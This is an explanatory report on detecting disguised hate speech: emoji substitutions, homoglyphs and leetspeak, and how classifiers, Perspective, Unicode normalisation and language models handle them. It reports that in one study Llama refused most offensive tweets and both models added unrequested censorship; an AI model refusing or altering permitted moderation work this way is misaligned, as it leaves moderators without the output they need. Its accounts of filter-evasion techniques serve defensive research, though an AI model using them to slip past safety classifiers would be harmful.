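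### Tests that compare plain and altered wording

The clearest test of whether substitutions work would be to post the same material many times from comparable accounts, randomly assign each post plain or altered wording, and record flags, removals and views separately. The closest published studies changed how TikTok videos presented sensitive words, or which words they contained, and measured only views.

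Accelerate Change, a group that made videos encouraging Americans to vote, ran one such test before the November 2022 midterm elections. Gizmodo describes 20 pairs of nearly identical TikTok videos in which an influencer either said phrases such as "get out the vote" aloud or showed them on a handwritten sign. The versions with signs received three times as many views. In a statement quoted by Tubefilter (2022), the group's president, Peter Murray, concluded that TikTok was "suppressing more than 65% of voting video views". That percentage seems to restate the same result, since a third of the views is about 67% fewer.

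The test was better than comparing unrelated posts, but it doesn't establish suppression. The videos had about 370,000 views in total. If these divided three to one, the versions with signs had about 185,000 more views than the spoken ones, and one or two popular videos could account for that. A handwritten sign may also make people stop scrolling. The signs used ordinary spelling rather than disguised words, and software may be able to read them. Gizmodo itself cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from one limited study.

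In *Identifying Political Manipulation Behind TikTok's Algorithm*, Chen and colleagues (2026) registered a plan to upload TikTok videos containing politically sensitive text that the software can read but people can't see. They will compare terms such as "West Turkistan" and "Xinjiang" by counting each video's views over its first 12 hours. Because viewers can't see the terms, their reactions to them couldn't explain a difference in views.

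The experiment is due to run until 31 December 2026. It should help show whether TikTok gives videos fewer views because of particular words, as many creators assume. It won't test whether a respelling or an emoji would restore those views, because the researchers are comparing different terms, not plain and disguised versions of the same term.

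## How well do automated systems detect emoji-based hate?

Outsiders can't see which posts a platform's software missed, but they can test a detector on sentences they have already labelled. *HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tested detectors this way and found that they missed most hateful sentences in which an emoji replaced the name of a group. Retraining on about 2,000 examples fixed much of the problem. In newer tests, language models still do worse when emoji replace words, although some are barely affected.

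### Seven kinds of test sentence

Kirk and colleagues reviewed earlier research on abusive emoji and studied a sample of 3,295 tweets from a two-week search of Twitter. They sorted the emoji-based hate they found into seven types and wrote sentence templates for each, with one gap for a group and another for an emoji. The groups were women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people and Muslims. Filling the gaps produced 2,126 hateful sentences.

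| Test | What the emoji does | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Verb swap | Replaces a threatening verb | 300 |
| Identity swap | Replaces the name of the group | 120 |
| Descriptor swap | Replaces an insulting noun or an expression of disgust | 260 |
| Double swap | Makes two of these replacements in one sentence | 288 |
| Append | Turns a neutral sentence hostile | 288 |
| Positive confounder | Adds a friendly face or gesture to a hateful sentence | 440 |
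| Emoji leetspeak | Replaces a letter or part of a word | 430 |

A detector could do well on these sentences by flagging everything that contains an angry emoji. To catch this, the researchers wrote another 1,804 sentences that differ as little as possible from the hateful ones, for a total of 3,930. Some have a harmless target, as in "I hate pizza". Others keep the group but reverse the feeling from hate to love. A third set drops the emoji or replaces it with a word. Most of that set is still hateful, so it shows whether a detector fails because of the emoji or would have failed anyway.

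Three annotators labelled every sentence. They disagreed about 289 or thought them unrealistic, and the researchers replaced 119 of those.

### What the detectors got wrong

One of the two existing detectors was Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. Kirk and colleagues used its score for attacks on identity and counted anything above 50% as hate. The other was an academic model trained on a large collection of hate speech that contained few emoji. The table compares them with the first model the team retrained on emoji. Accuracy is the share of sentences a detector labelled correctly.

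| Detector | All sentences | Hateful sentences | Harmless sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.689 | 0.706 | 0.653 |
| Text-trained model | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.799 |
| First emoji-trained model | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.825 |

About two thirds of the sentences are hateful, so a program that called everything hateful would score 0.675. Perspective barely beat that.

When an emoji replaced the group's name, Perspective's accuracy was 0.14, the text-trained model's was 0.33, and the retrained models' was about 0.83. Perspective scored 0.98 on the same statements with the name written out, so its errors came from the emoji substitution rather than the hateful wording.

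The group's name also led detectors to make the opposite error, flagging harmless sentences as hateful. In one set of harmless sentences, the name stayed in place but a friendly emoji, such as a heart, replaced the threatening one. Perspective labelled only 20% of these correctly and the text-trained model 42%. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the detectors relied too heavily on the name and did not account for the feeling the emoji conveyed. This explains why they missed insults that left out the name as well as flagging compliments that included it.

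Retraining raised accuracy on the friendly sentences to between 73% and 77%, but it hardly helped with plain statements such as "My new manager is" followed by the name of a group. Perspective got 35% of those right, and two of the retrained models got 45% and 43%. These sentences contain no emoji and nothing hostile. They resemble the ordinary posts about identity that many TikTok creators say they disguise for fear of removal. That fear is plausible, though TikTok may not use a detector like these.

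Perspective's errors were also uneven between groups, especially for women and disabled people. The final retrained model was more consistent.

### Training on sentences written to fool the model

To build a better detector, the team asked ten trained annotators to write realistic sentences, each with at least one emoji, that the text-trained model would mislabel. Two other annotators checked each sentence, and an expert settled disagreements. The annotators then changed the emoji or a few words to make a hateful sentence harmless or a harmless one hateful. A model trained on both versions can't succeed by learning that a particular emoji always means hate.

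At the end of the week, the researchers retrained the model on the new sentences and the older text. The annotators then tried to fool the new version. Three weekly rounds produced 5,912 sentences.

In the first round, more than 60% of the annotators' original sentences fooled the model. Retraining the model once lowered that share by 24 percentage points, and a second retraining lowered it by only one more point.

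The researchers measured the improvement with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct. Suppose a set contains 100 hateful posts, and a detector flags 80 posts, of which 60 are hateful. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or only the most obvious cases.

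On test sentences from the three emoji rounds, the text-trained model had an F1 of 0.490. One round of retraining with about 2,000 emoji examples raised it to 0.769. Two more rounds did not improve it further, with scores of 0.762 and 0.755. On older test sentences without emoji, F1 fell only slightly after the first round, from 0.847 to 0.837.

The starting score of 0.490 is low partly because annotators wrote the first round specifically to fool that model. If the test sentences are split evenly between hateful and harmless, as the full dataset is, the published F1 and accuracy figures imply that recall roughly doubled, from about 40% to about 81%. They also imply an increase in false positives that F1 alone does not show, with the share of harmless sentences wrongly flagged rising from about 23% to about 30%. These sentences are deliberately difficult, so neither rate applies to everyday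 comments.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge limits to the 3,930 test sentences. The sentences are short, synthetic, in English and designed to have clear answers, so a high score rules out particular weaknesses but doesn't prove that a detector works on real posts. They use 36 emoji and cover only six groups. Jews are not among those groups, so the test leaves out antisemitic uses of the juice-box and rat emoji. Each sentence also has to make sense on its own, which excludes abuse that depends on context, such as a row of ape emoji under a footballer's photograph.

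### Perspective's last month

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but it will close after 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access in February and will not help users move to another tool.

The closure matters because much of the evidence on automated detection depends on Perspective. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

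Perspective's old scores are hard to interpret because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions or publishing a full record of changes. When other researchers rescored one widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The 0.689 in the emoji test therefore describes Perspective as it was in 2021. A later version may have done better or worse, and after this month nobody will be able to check. Kirk and colleagues published their test sentences, training data and final model, so other researchers can still repeat the test on that model.

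Perspective also received only a short text, with no information about who wrote a comment, whom it addressed or what it answered, so identical words got identical scores everywhere. Hartmann and colleagues point out that most classifiers of the period worked this way. They link this design to well-known errors, such as flagging people who quote abuse to condemn it and missing hate that depends on background knowledge. Hate expressed through an emoji with a coded meaning depends on such knowledge.

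### Language models and Chinese emoji

Large language models might be expected to cope better with emoji than the detectors of 2021, because they were trained on far more text, including much informal writing. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them. The researchers took 2,533 Chinese sentences that earlier work had labelled as offensive or hateful, used a language model to find the toxic words, and replaced those words in eight ways, including with emoji. Native speakers rated the results for readability, and the researchers dropped sentences that scored below 3 out of 5. The sentences with emoji averaged 3.9.

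The table shows the share of toxic sentences that each model found when its instructions were in Chinese.

| Model | Original wording | With emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| GLM-4-Air | 89.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| o3-mini | 91.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1% | 59.4% |
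| R1-Llama-8B | 72.5% | 58.4% |

The variation between models matters more than the average. Two models lost about a point or less, while DeepSeek-V3 lost nearly 24. Chinese developers made both the best model and one of the worst, so training on Chinese text doesn't by itself determine how well a model does. The language of the instructions also made a large difference. GPT-4o found only 46.1% of the emoji versions when the researchers gave it the same task in English.

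These are recall figures, and a model can raise its recall simply by flagging more sentences, harmless ones included. Yang and colleagues showed this when they tried to improve GPT-4o-mini with small sets of examples. Adding ten worked examples of each kind of disguise to the instructions raised recall on emoji from 73.5% to 88.4%, while the share of harmless sentences flagged rose only from 2.7% to 4.0%. They then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on just ten examples. Recall reached 95.1%, but the model flagged 30.6% of harmless sentences. Using 20 or 40 examples did not fix this problem.

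Native speakers checked whether the models had interpreted the disguised text correctly and found that they often had not. The fine-tuned model labelled one harmless post as toxic. The post's writer admired somebody who runs five kilometres a day and joked, using a leg emoji, that the writer's own leg would break. The model had apparently learned to treat odd-looking text as suspect, which could lead it to flag other harmless posts on a platform where people use emoji constantly.

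This seems to conflict with the Hatemoji result, where a small amount of training helped a lot. The experiments differ in several ways, but the most likely explanation is the training data. Kirk and colleagues used about 2,000 examples, half of them hateful, and paired each with a near-identical sentence that had the opposite label. They also mixed these with a very large body of older text. Ten examples can't teach a model much beyond a general association between emoji and hate.

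Yang and colleagues tested the detection of toxicity, which includes personal insults as well as hate. Developers have also released much stronger models since, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best current systems. Newer models still face the trade-off between catching more abuse and flagging too many harmless posts.

### Can a model tell which meaning applies?

*EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2025) tests the interpretation of ambiguous emoji outside hate speech. It has 1,000 sentences containing an ambiguous emoji, each paired with two short contexts that call for different readings. In one, a woman posts a bomb emoji after an announcement. The emoji is a figure of speech if the context says that the news was shocking, but means a real bomb if people were discussing military action.

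The researchers counted a pair as correct only if the model got both readings right. This is stricter than scoring each question separately, because a model that ignores the context and always gives the most common meaning could answer half the questions correctly without getting any pair right. GPT-4, the best model they tested, answered 75.2% of the questions and 58.8% of the pairs correctly. Humans scored above 88% on both measures.

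All the leading models in the test did worst when the meaning depended on social intent, such as whether a gesture was friendly or patronising. GPT-4 got 54.2% of those pairs right and Gemini 2.5 got 28.5%. Moderators need to make this kind of judgement when a clown or smile emoji follows a remark about someone's religion. The scores should be read with caution because GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own, and newer models would probably score higher. Still, the test shows that a model can learn both meanings of an emoji and fail to switch between them.

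Emoji-based hate also tends to lack the cues that make other hate easy to find. Ye, Song and colleagues report in *Profanity as a cue* that language models do worse on subtle hate without swearing and on harmless text with swearing, which suggests that they use swear words as a shortcut. That shortcut would not help them detect hate in a polite sentence with a hostile emoji. The study was not about emoji, so applying its findings to them is an inference.

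Language models also differ from one another as detectors. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences and found that the same sentence could get markedly different scores, particularly for some demographic groups. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation service from the company Mistral treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that combined them with praise, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. A platform that adopts a language model therefore also adopts that model's threshold, so an emoji that passes on one platform may be flagged on another.

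### Changing the emoji instead of removing the post

Zhou and colleagues, whose tweets from 2019 show one emoji softening an insult in one place and sharpening it in another, also tried a gentler response than removal. They had GPT-4o work through each tweet in four steps:

1. Decide whether the tweet is offensive and, if so, in what way.
2. Decide what role each emoji plays in the offence.
3. Suggest a replacement for any emoji that is offensive in itself or intensifies the offence.
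4. Summarise the reasons for the user.

The process suggested new emoji for 7,142 of the 9,285 offensive tweets. For the others, it found no emoji that carried or intensified the offence.

To test whether the changes helped, the researchers showed annotators 200 tweets in their original form, after the four steps, and after a simple request to make the emoji less offensive. Annotators saw the versions in random order, not side by side. On a scale from 1 (not offensive) to 5, the average rating fell from 3.00 for the originals to 2.58 with the four steps. The simple request lowered it only to 2.94, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Ratings of clarity and fluency hardly changed.

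Changing the emoji lowered ratings most for racial and ethnic offence, by 0.94, and had almost no effect on ratings for personal attacks. Most of the reduction came from tweets that were mild to begin with. One tweet that compared politicians to dog mess stayed at 4 after its emoji changed, because the words still made the comparison. For severe abuse, a platform would gain little from changing the emoji, and it would have to decide whether to help someone phrase a racist message more politely.

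The results for dehumanising emoji are inconsistent. Overall, annotators saw them in 16.5% of the four-step versions and 12.5% of the simple ones, but in the breakdown by kind of offence, the four-step process removed more of them. One set of figures may have its columns reversed.

The experiment also starts with tweets that software had already identified as offensive, and no independent check shows how often GPT-4o assigned an emoji the right role. Its results are therefore better evidence about softening offensive posts than about finding them. The annotators judged the tweets from an American point of view. Nobody has asked users whether they would accept the suggestions, and those who chose an emoji to insult someone have a reason to refuse.

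### Why most flags can be wrong

Tests usually contain a large share of hateful sentences, whereas most comments with any given emoji are harmless. Most people underestimate how much this difference changes the meaning of a detector's score.

If 1% of 1,000,000 comments containing a particular emoji were hateful, a detector with 90% recall would find 9,000 of the 10,000 hateful comments and miss 1,000. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the 990,000 harmless comments, that would add 49,500 false flags. Only about 15% of its 58,500 flags would be correct.

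These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is typical. The detector labels about 95% of the comments correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would be right 99% of the time, so accuracy is a nearly useless measure here. The next table uses the same detector and changes only the share of comments that are hateful.

| Hateful share of comments | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
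|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

In the last row, which resembles a balanced research dataset, the detector would have an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.26 in the 1% row.

The same sum shows what the Chinese fine-tuning result would cost. Suppose GPT-4o-mini's measured rates held for the million comments of which 1% are hateful. (They probably wouldn't hold exactly, since they come from a different kind of text.)

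| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Hateful comments found | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | about 7,300 | about 26,800 |
| Examples in the instructions | about 8,800 | about 39,500 |
| Fine-tuned on ten examples | about 9,500 | about 302,800 |

Fine-tuning the model lets it detect about 2,200 more hateful comments than the unchanged model, but it also wrongly flags 276,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 128 for each additional hateful comment detected. Putting examples in the instructions adds between eight and nine wrongly flagged comments for each additional hateful one.

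Whether 49,500 wrong flags are tolerable depends on what the platform does with flagged comments. If it deletes them, tens of thousands of people lose a harmless post, and some of them will start writing in code. If it sends them to human reviewers, it needs enough reviewers for 58,500 comments, most of them harmless. The platform can also require a higher score before flagging a comment, which reduces the wrong flags but lets more hate through. For half of the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of harmless comments.

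### A list of banned emoji

At the extreme, a blocklist that removed every comment with the emoji in the example would catch all 10,000 hateful comments but also remove 990,000 non-hateful ones. Even the emoji most closely associated with offence have many innocent uses. An emoji could pass the 30% threshold that Zhou and colleagues used and still be inoffensive in most tweets.

Context helps for two reasons. It supplies the meaning, as in the paired sentences about the bomb, and it indicates how common hate is likely to be, which affects how many flags are correct. If a zoo's page had 1,000 comments with a monkey emoji, one of them hateful, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate as before would produce about 50 wrong flags and at most one correct one. If the page of a Black footballer who had just missed a penalty had 1,000 such comments, 600 of them hateful, the same detector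 would produce 540 correct flags and 20 wrong ones. A platform that takes account of the page can therefore act quickly on the footballer's page and leave the zoo's alone, whereas a list of emoji would treat both pages the same.

This requires a system that receives more than the comment. The extra input raises costs, and a platform may not want to run a large model on every reply on a busy page.

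Context doesn't help a system detect a new code unless a surrounding comment explains it. Zhou and colleagues warn that language models may not recognize offensive uses that appear after their last training update. For example, a model trained before late 2023 would not have learned that the fire extinguisher emoji could be an insult to Jews.

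## How can software undo homoglyphs and other disguised letters?

A platform can catch "cоffee" with a Cyrillic о by converting both the post and the blocklist to a common form and then comparing them. Several methods do this, and they differ in which disguises they undo and which ordinary writers' text they mishandle.

### Compatibility normalisation

Unicode can often store the same text in more than one way. The letter é, for example, can be a single code point or an e followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium defines four "normal forms", procedures that reduce such variants to one version. NFC and NFD affect only variants that should always look and behave alike, such as the two versions of é. NFKC and NFKD also replace characters that have the same basic meaning but a different style. The Consortium suggests these two for loose matching, which a blocklist needs.

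NFKC turns 𝕔𝕠𝕗𝕗𝕖𝕖 into "coffee" because Unicode's data list each of those characters as a font variant of an ordinary letter. It doesn't change the Cyrillic о, because Unicode treats it as a letter of another alphabet, not a variant of the Latin o. It also keeps the dots in "cöffee". A program can separate the dots from the o and delete them, but this turns the German word *schön* ("beautiful") into *schon* ("already") and misspells many people's names.

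Even without that extra step, NFKC loses information. Di Cristofaro notes that it turns 2⁵ into 25. It would also alter 31 emoji, counting variants. The trade mark sign, for example, becomes the letters TM. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020) similarly warns that changing the style of a letter can change the meaning of a mathematical formula.

### Comparing words by shape

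To match a Cyrillic о with a Latin o, a program needs a list of characters that look alike. The Unicode Consortium publishes one with *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39). The list has about 6,565 entries, according to the blogger paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Each entry gives a character's "prototype", the character or characters that represent its shape. The prototype of the Cyrillic с is the Latin c, and that of œ is o followed by e.

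A program uses the list to compute a "skeleton" of a word:

1. It splits accented letters into letters and accents.
2. It deletes characters that normally have no visible shape, such as zero-width characters.
3. It replaces each remaining character with its prototype.
4. It splits accented letters again, in case the replacements introduced new ones.

For "cоffee", only the third step changes anything, and the result is "coffee". The ordinary word has the same skeleton, so the standard counts the two as confusable. (For text that runs from right to left, such as Hebrew, the program first puts the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen.)

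Skeletons are meant for comparing text rather than reading it. The digit 1 has the letter l as its prototype, so "11 coffees" becomes "ll coffees". The Russian word for coffee, кофе, would become a mixture of scripts, because о and е look identical to Latin letters and ф doesn't. The Unicode Consortium calls the output a "hodgepodge of different scripts" and says programs should not use it as a normalised version of a name or address.

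Comparing words by shape also ignores which language they are in. The Russian word сор ("litter") has the same skeleton as the English word "cop", so a platform that blocked "cop" would also flag Russian posts about litter. The list of lookalike characters also treats the dotted i and the dotless ı as equivalent, because they look the same under an accent. They are different letters in Turkish, where *sınır* ("border") would match *sinir* ("nerve").

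The list is also incomplete for moderation. Its compilers concentrated on characters allowed in identifiers such as web addresses, and judged likeness in common fonts. It doesn't match 3 with e, so leetspeak such as "c0ff33" usually gets through. It also conflicts with NFKC on the 31 characters in paultendo's title. One is ſ, the long s of old printed books, which looks like an f but means s. A platform that uses both can therefore get different results depending on which it applies first.

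### Checking for mixed scripts

Another approach is to flag any word whose characters couldn't all come from a single script. "Cоffee" is flagged because its "о" is Cyrillic and its other five letters are Latin. This check doesn't require matching the Cyrillic letter to the one it resembles, so it can flag look-alikes that are missing from the list. But it can't recover the original word.

A check for mixed scripts misses words written entirely in another script. The Unicode Consortium's example is "ѕсоре", which looks like "scope" but consists only of Cyrillic letters. The check also misses digits and mathematical letters, which Unicode doesn't assign to any one script. A program can look for whole words that could be spelled with lookalike letters from another script, but the Unicode Consortium warns that this is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

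The table shows how each method handles the disguises of "coffee".

| What the user writes | Matches after NFKC? | Has the same skeleton? | Fails the mixed-script check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 𝕔𝕠𝕗𝕗𝕖𝕖 | Yes | Yes | No |
| cоffee, with a Cyrillic о | No | Yes | Yes |
| coffee, with a zero-width character inside | No | Yes | No |
| cöffee | No | No | No |
| c0ff33 | No | No | No |
| c.o.f.f.e.e | No | No | No |
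| ☕ | No | No | No |

People also mix scripts for ordinary reasons. The standard allows the mix of scripts normally used to write Japanese, Korean and Chinese, but its stricter settings still reject names such as "Toys-Я-Us". Russian speakers write "PDF-файл" for a PDF file. Uzbek speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) describes mixed strings as ordinary in Uzbek, so the usual rules don't reliably separate suspicious text from normal text.

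Checking each word for mixed scripts is safer than checking a whole post, because an English post that gives Kyiv's name in Ukrainian contains two scripts but no word that mixes them. A word that does mix scripts is a reason to examine the post more closely, not to remove it.

### Removing invisible characters

Software can restore a word like "coffee" by deleting any zero-width characters hidden in it, but some languages need these characters. In a Persian example from the Unicode Consortium, a word means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. In Sinhala, deleting the zero-width joiner from the name of Sri Lanka spoils its first syllable. The Unicode standard therefore recommends that systems aiming for natural spelling permit these characters only where a language needs them.

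Emoji sequences such as the transgender flag need their joiners too. Di Cristofaro avoids such problems by replacing each emoji with its official name before normalising the rest of the text. A platform could do the same, or leave complete emoji sequences intact while deleting invisible characters elsewhere.

### Repairing the spelling or reading the text as an image

A program can turn "c0ff33" back into "coffee" by replacing digits with the letters they resemble, but it has to leave the 3 in "3 coffees" alone. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, has a clean-up step that converts Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes to Latin letters, reverses leetspeak, rejoins spaced-out letters and shortens runs of repeated letters. The step leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses unchanged.

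A spelling corrector looks for dictionary words that are a few edits away from what the user wrote. It can repair disguises missing from a lookup table, but it can also turn the surname Coffey into "coffee". *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* cites earlier research in which such overcorrection was the main failure when correctors were used on a new kind of text. Slang, dialect and unfamiliar names carry this risk. Checking first whether a word needs correction reduces the problem.

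A platform could also draw the post as an image and use optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from pictures. This removes invisible characters and doesn't require a list of look-alikes. But the software still has to identify which alphabet a shape belongs to. That is hard in Uzbek, and the 2026 paper is about repairing the look-alike errors that OCR itself makes. The result also depends on the font, and processing every post as an image would take far more computation than looking up characters in a table.

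Software that reads disguised text correctly may still miss a rule violation. *SinoGlyphBench* tested 12 models, including some that accept images, and found that they had trouble with visually altered Chinese characters. They failed at three points: reading the visible characters, working out the intended message and judging whether it broke the rules. OCR helps mainly with the first of these.

### Hateful tweets with real homoglyphs

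Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested detectors on homoglyphs that people had actually used. They took 41 offensive English words, replaced one letter at a time with a Cyrillic look-alike, and searched Twitter for the altered spellings in December 2022. They found 90,788 tweets by 31,878 accounts. The tweets averaged nearly 17 non-Latin characters each, not counting emoji. Look-alikes for e, o and a were the most common.

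Two annotators labelled a random sample of 700 tweets and classed 40% as hate speech, most of it misogynistic. The researchers searched only for offensive words, so the 40% figure can't be generalised to all tweets with homoglyphs. They also couldn't find tweets that Twitter had already deleted.

The researchers ran seven existing hate speech detectors on three versions of the sample. They left one version unchanged, replaced only the Cyrillic look-alikes in another using a table of 28 characters, and replaced all the non-Latin look-alikes in the third, partly by hand.

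| Version of the 700 tweets | F1 of the seven detectors |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 to 0.52 |
| Cyrillic look-alikes replaced | 0.52 to 0.67 |
| All non-Latin look-alikes replaced | 0.59 to 0.71 |

The short Cyrillic table achieved about 85% of the average F1 improvement from complete repair. It had an advantage because the researchers had searched for Cyrillic letters, which made up most of the disguises. The table would not help with tweets written in mathematical letters.

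The scores after repair are less impressive than they look, because 40% of the tweets were hateful and a program that flagged all 700 would have an F1 of 0.57. After full repair, one detector flagged about 600 of the 700, finding 98% of the hateful tweets with a precision of only 46%. Another improved more usefully, finding 48% of the hateful tweets instead of 2%, with a precision of 81%. Removing the disguise lets a detector work as it would on ordinary text, which several of these detectors weren't very good at classifying.

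The homoglyphs also led Twitter to mislabel the language of many tweets. Twitter classed 62% of the full collection as Czech, which doesn't use Cyrillic letters, and only 24% as English. Annotators judged 92% of the sampled tweets to be in English, but Twitter labelled only 21% of them that way. If a platform uses such labels to choose a classifier, a homoglyph could send an English post to a classifier trained on another language. Relying on the labels to protect genuine Russian posts from conversion would also be risky.

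Cooper and colleagues looked for existing software that could restore the original letters, but found none that handled every look-alike. Some programs convert letters by sound. The Cyrillic с sounds like an s, so "сoffee" spelled with a Cyrillic с would become "soffee". Another tool deleted most of the Cyrillic look-alikes, which would turn "coffee" spelled with a Cyrillic о into "cffee".

### Repair by language models

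Two years later the same researchers asked whether a language model could restore the original letters without a fixed list of homoglyphs. Users in their collection had adopted new homoglyphs every year from 2009 to 2022, so any list would eventually become outdated.

To test repairs on disguised tweets with known originals, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, worked out the normal spelling of 982 disguised words from the earlier collection and inserted the disguises into another set of tweets. This produced 29,846 altered tweets. They then gave GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B a few worked examples and tried two kinds of repair. In direct repair, the model replaces the look-alikes itself. In indirect repair, a program first replaces every non-Latin character with an underscore, as in "c_ffee", and the model fills in the blanks.

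The researchers measured success by cosine similarity, a score of how closely two texts match, where 1 is the closest. They tested on the 700 real tweets from the earlier study and most of the altered ones.

| Repair method | Altered tweets | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Unidecode, which converts letters largely by sound | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 |
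| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |

NFKD made no difference to the real tweets, as expected when most of the disguises are Cyrillic. Llama did better than Unidecode on the artificially altered tweets but worse on the real ones, which were more heavily disguised. The real tweets differed from their clean versions by nearly 11 characters on average, compared with about 6 for the altered ones. Testing only on altered tweets would therefore have overstated Llama's usefulness.

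GPT-4o-mini's direct repairs were good enough for hate speech detection. Four detectors had F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.52 on the disguised tweets and between 0.56 and 0.69 on the tweets GPT-4o-mini had repaired. Each detector's score on those repaired tweets was within 0.02 of its score on tweets that people had repaired.

The failures are awkward for a moderation system:

- **Refusals.** With one set of examples, Llama refused to process 95% of the tweets used for tuning. High refusal rates usually occurred when the examples contained offensive language, which moderation software has to handle. GPT-4o-mini never refused.
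- **Censorship.** Both models sometimes replaced letters in swear words with asterisks, even though nobody had asked them to. The repaired text then contained a new disguise.
- **Unfilled blanks.** In a sample of 200 tweets, 15 of GPT-4o-mini's indirect repairs and 20 of Llama's still contained underscores, most often in hashtags.
- **Nothing to go on.** Some users had replaced every letter of a word. Indirect repair turns such a word into a row of underscores, so the model has to guess it from the rest of the tweet.

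Cooper and colleagues compared the models with four existing tools but not with the skeleton method or their own table from 2023. None of the four tools raised any detector's F1 above 0.52, whereas in 2023 the table raised all seven detectors tested to between 0.52 and 0.67 on the same tweets. It is therefore unclear how much a language model adds to a good table, which costs almost nothing to run. It would be sensible to use the table first and send a model only the words the table can't resolve. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably make better repairs, though they could still refuse or censor.

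### Training on disguised text

A platform can instead train the classifier to recognise disguises. In the 2023 study, detectors trained on part of the disguised sample and tested on the rest had F1 scores from 0.41 to 0.88, with five of the seven above 0.85. Most of this gain probably came from learning what these particular tweets were like. In the 2025 study, training on tweets that people had repaired also raised F1, from 0.57–0.71 to 0.91–0.94, although those tweets contained no disguises.

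An earlier detector by Huertas-García and colleagues learned from examples to find disguised words and identify the technique used, but it doesn't restore the spelling. The researchers trained it on about 271,000 texts in English, Spanish, French, Italian and German, which they had altered with their own program. On further texts from the same program, the best version had a weighted F1 of 0.8795, an average that gives more weight to the more common techniques. It did best in German (0.9069) and worst in English (0.8126), and did worse on reordered syllables than on leetspeak or punctuation.

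These scores come from a test in which one program made both the training and the test examples. Huertas-García and colleagues also tested the detector on text altered by a different program. They report that it recognised new tricks, such as upside-down letters, but struggled with altered articles and pronouns, probably because their own program had disguised only the most meaningful words in each text, so its training examples rarely included a disguised "the". This weakness matters little for detecting hate, since few people disguise "the" to evade a filter.

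The *Baszta* test from September 2026 has a similar weakness, because its developers wrote both the disguises and the software to undo them. They call the test a "partly closed loop", and it doesn't show how the classifier would cope with someone who kept trying new disguises. The developers altered 520 Polish prompts in six ways, which lowered the classifier's average F1 across categories from 0.496 to 0.405. The clean-up step recovered 6.9 of the 9 points lost, and after it the homoglyphs no longer changed any of the classifier's decisions.

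*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, is trained on raw text and normalises text only when in use. Its developers had originally normalised the training texts too, but this removed the disguised examples the detector could have learned from. In the 2025 tweet study, detectors trained and tested on tweets repaired by GPT-4o-mini did better than those trained and tested on disguised tweets. The two findings are compatible, because the tweet study didn't try training on disguised tweets and testing on repaired ones.

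More tests on disguises written by people would help settle these questions. Cooper and colleagues suggest using ANTHRO, a collection of more than 600,000 real examples of altered text. Studies in which researchers attack a classifier have shown that homoglyphs can defeat it, but they don't show what users usually do.

### Why the original text still matters

A platform should normalise a copy of each post and keep the original. Once NFKC has turned 2⁵ into 25, nobody can tell from the copy which one the user wrote. A moderator handling an appeal needs to see the original, with its accents and emoji intact. The platform also needs it to recompute skeletons when the Unicode Consortium updates its list of look-alikes, because skeletons from different versions may not match.

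Linguists have the same problem when they collect posts for research. Di Cristofaro solves this by putting the normalised word in the text and recording the original spelling in an attached tag. Searches then find every version of the word, and researchers can still study the decorative lettering.

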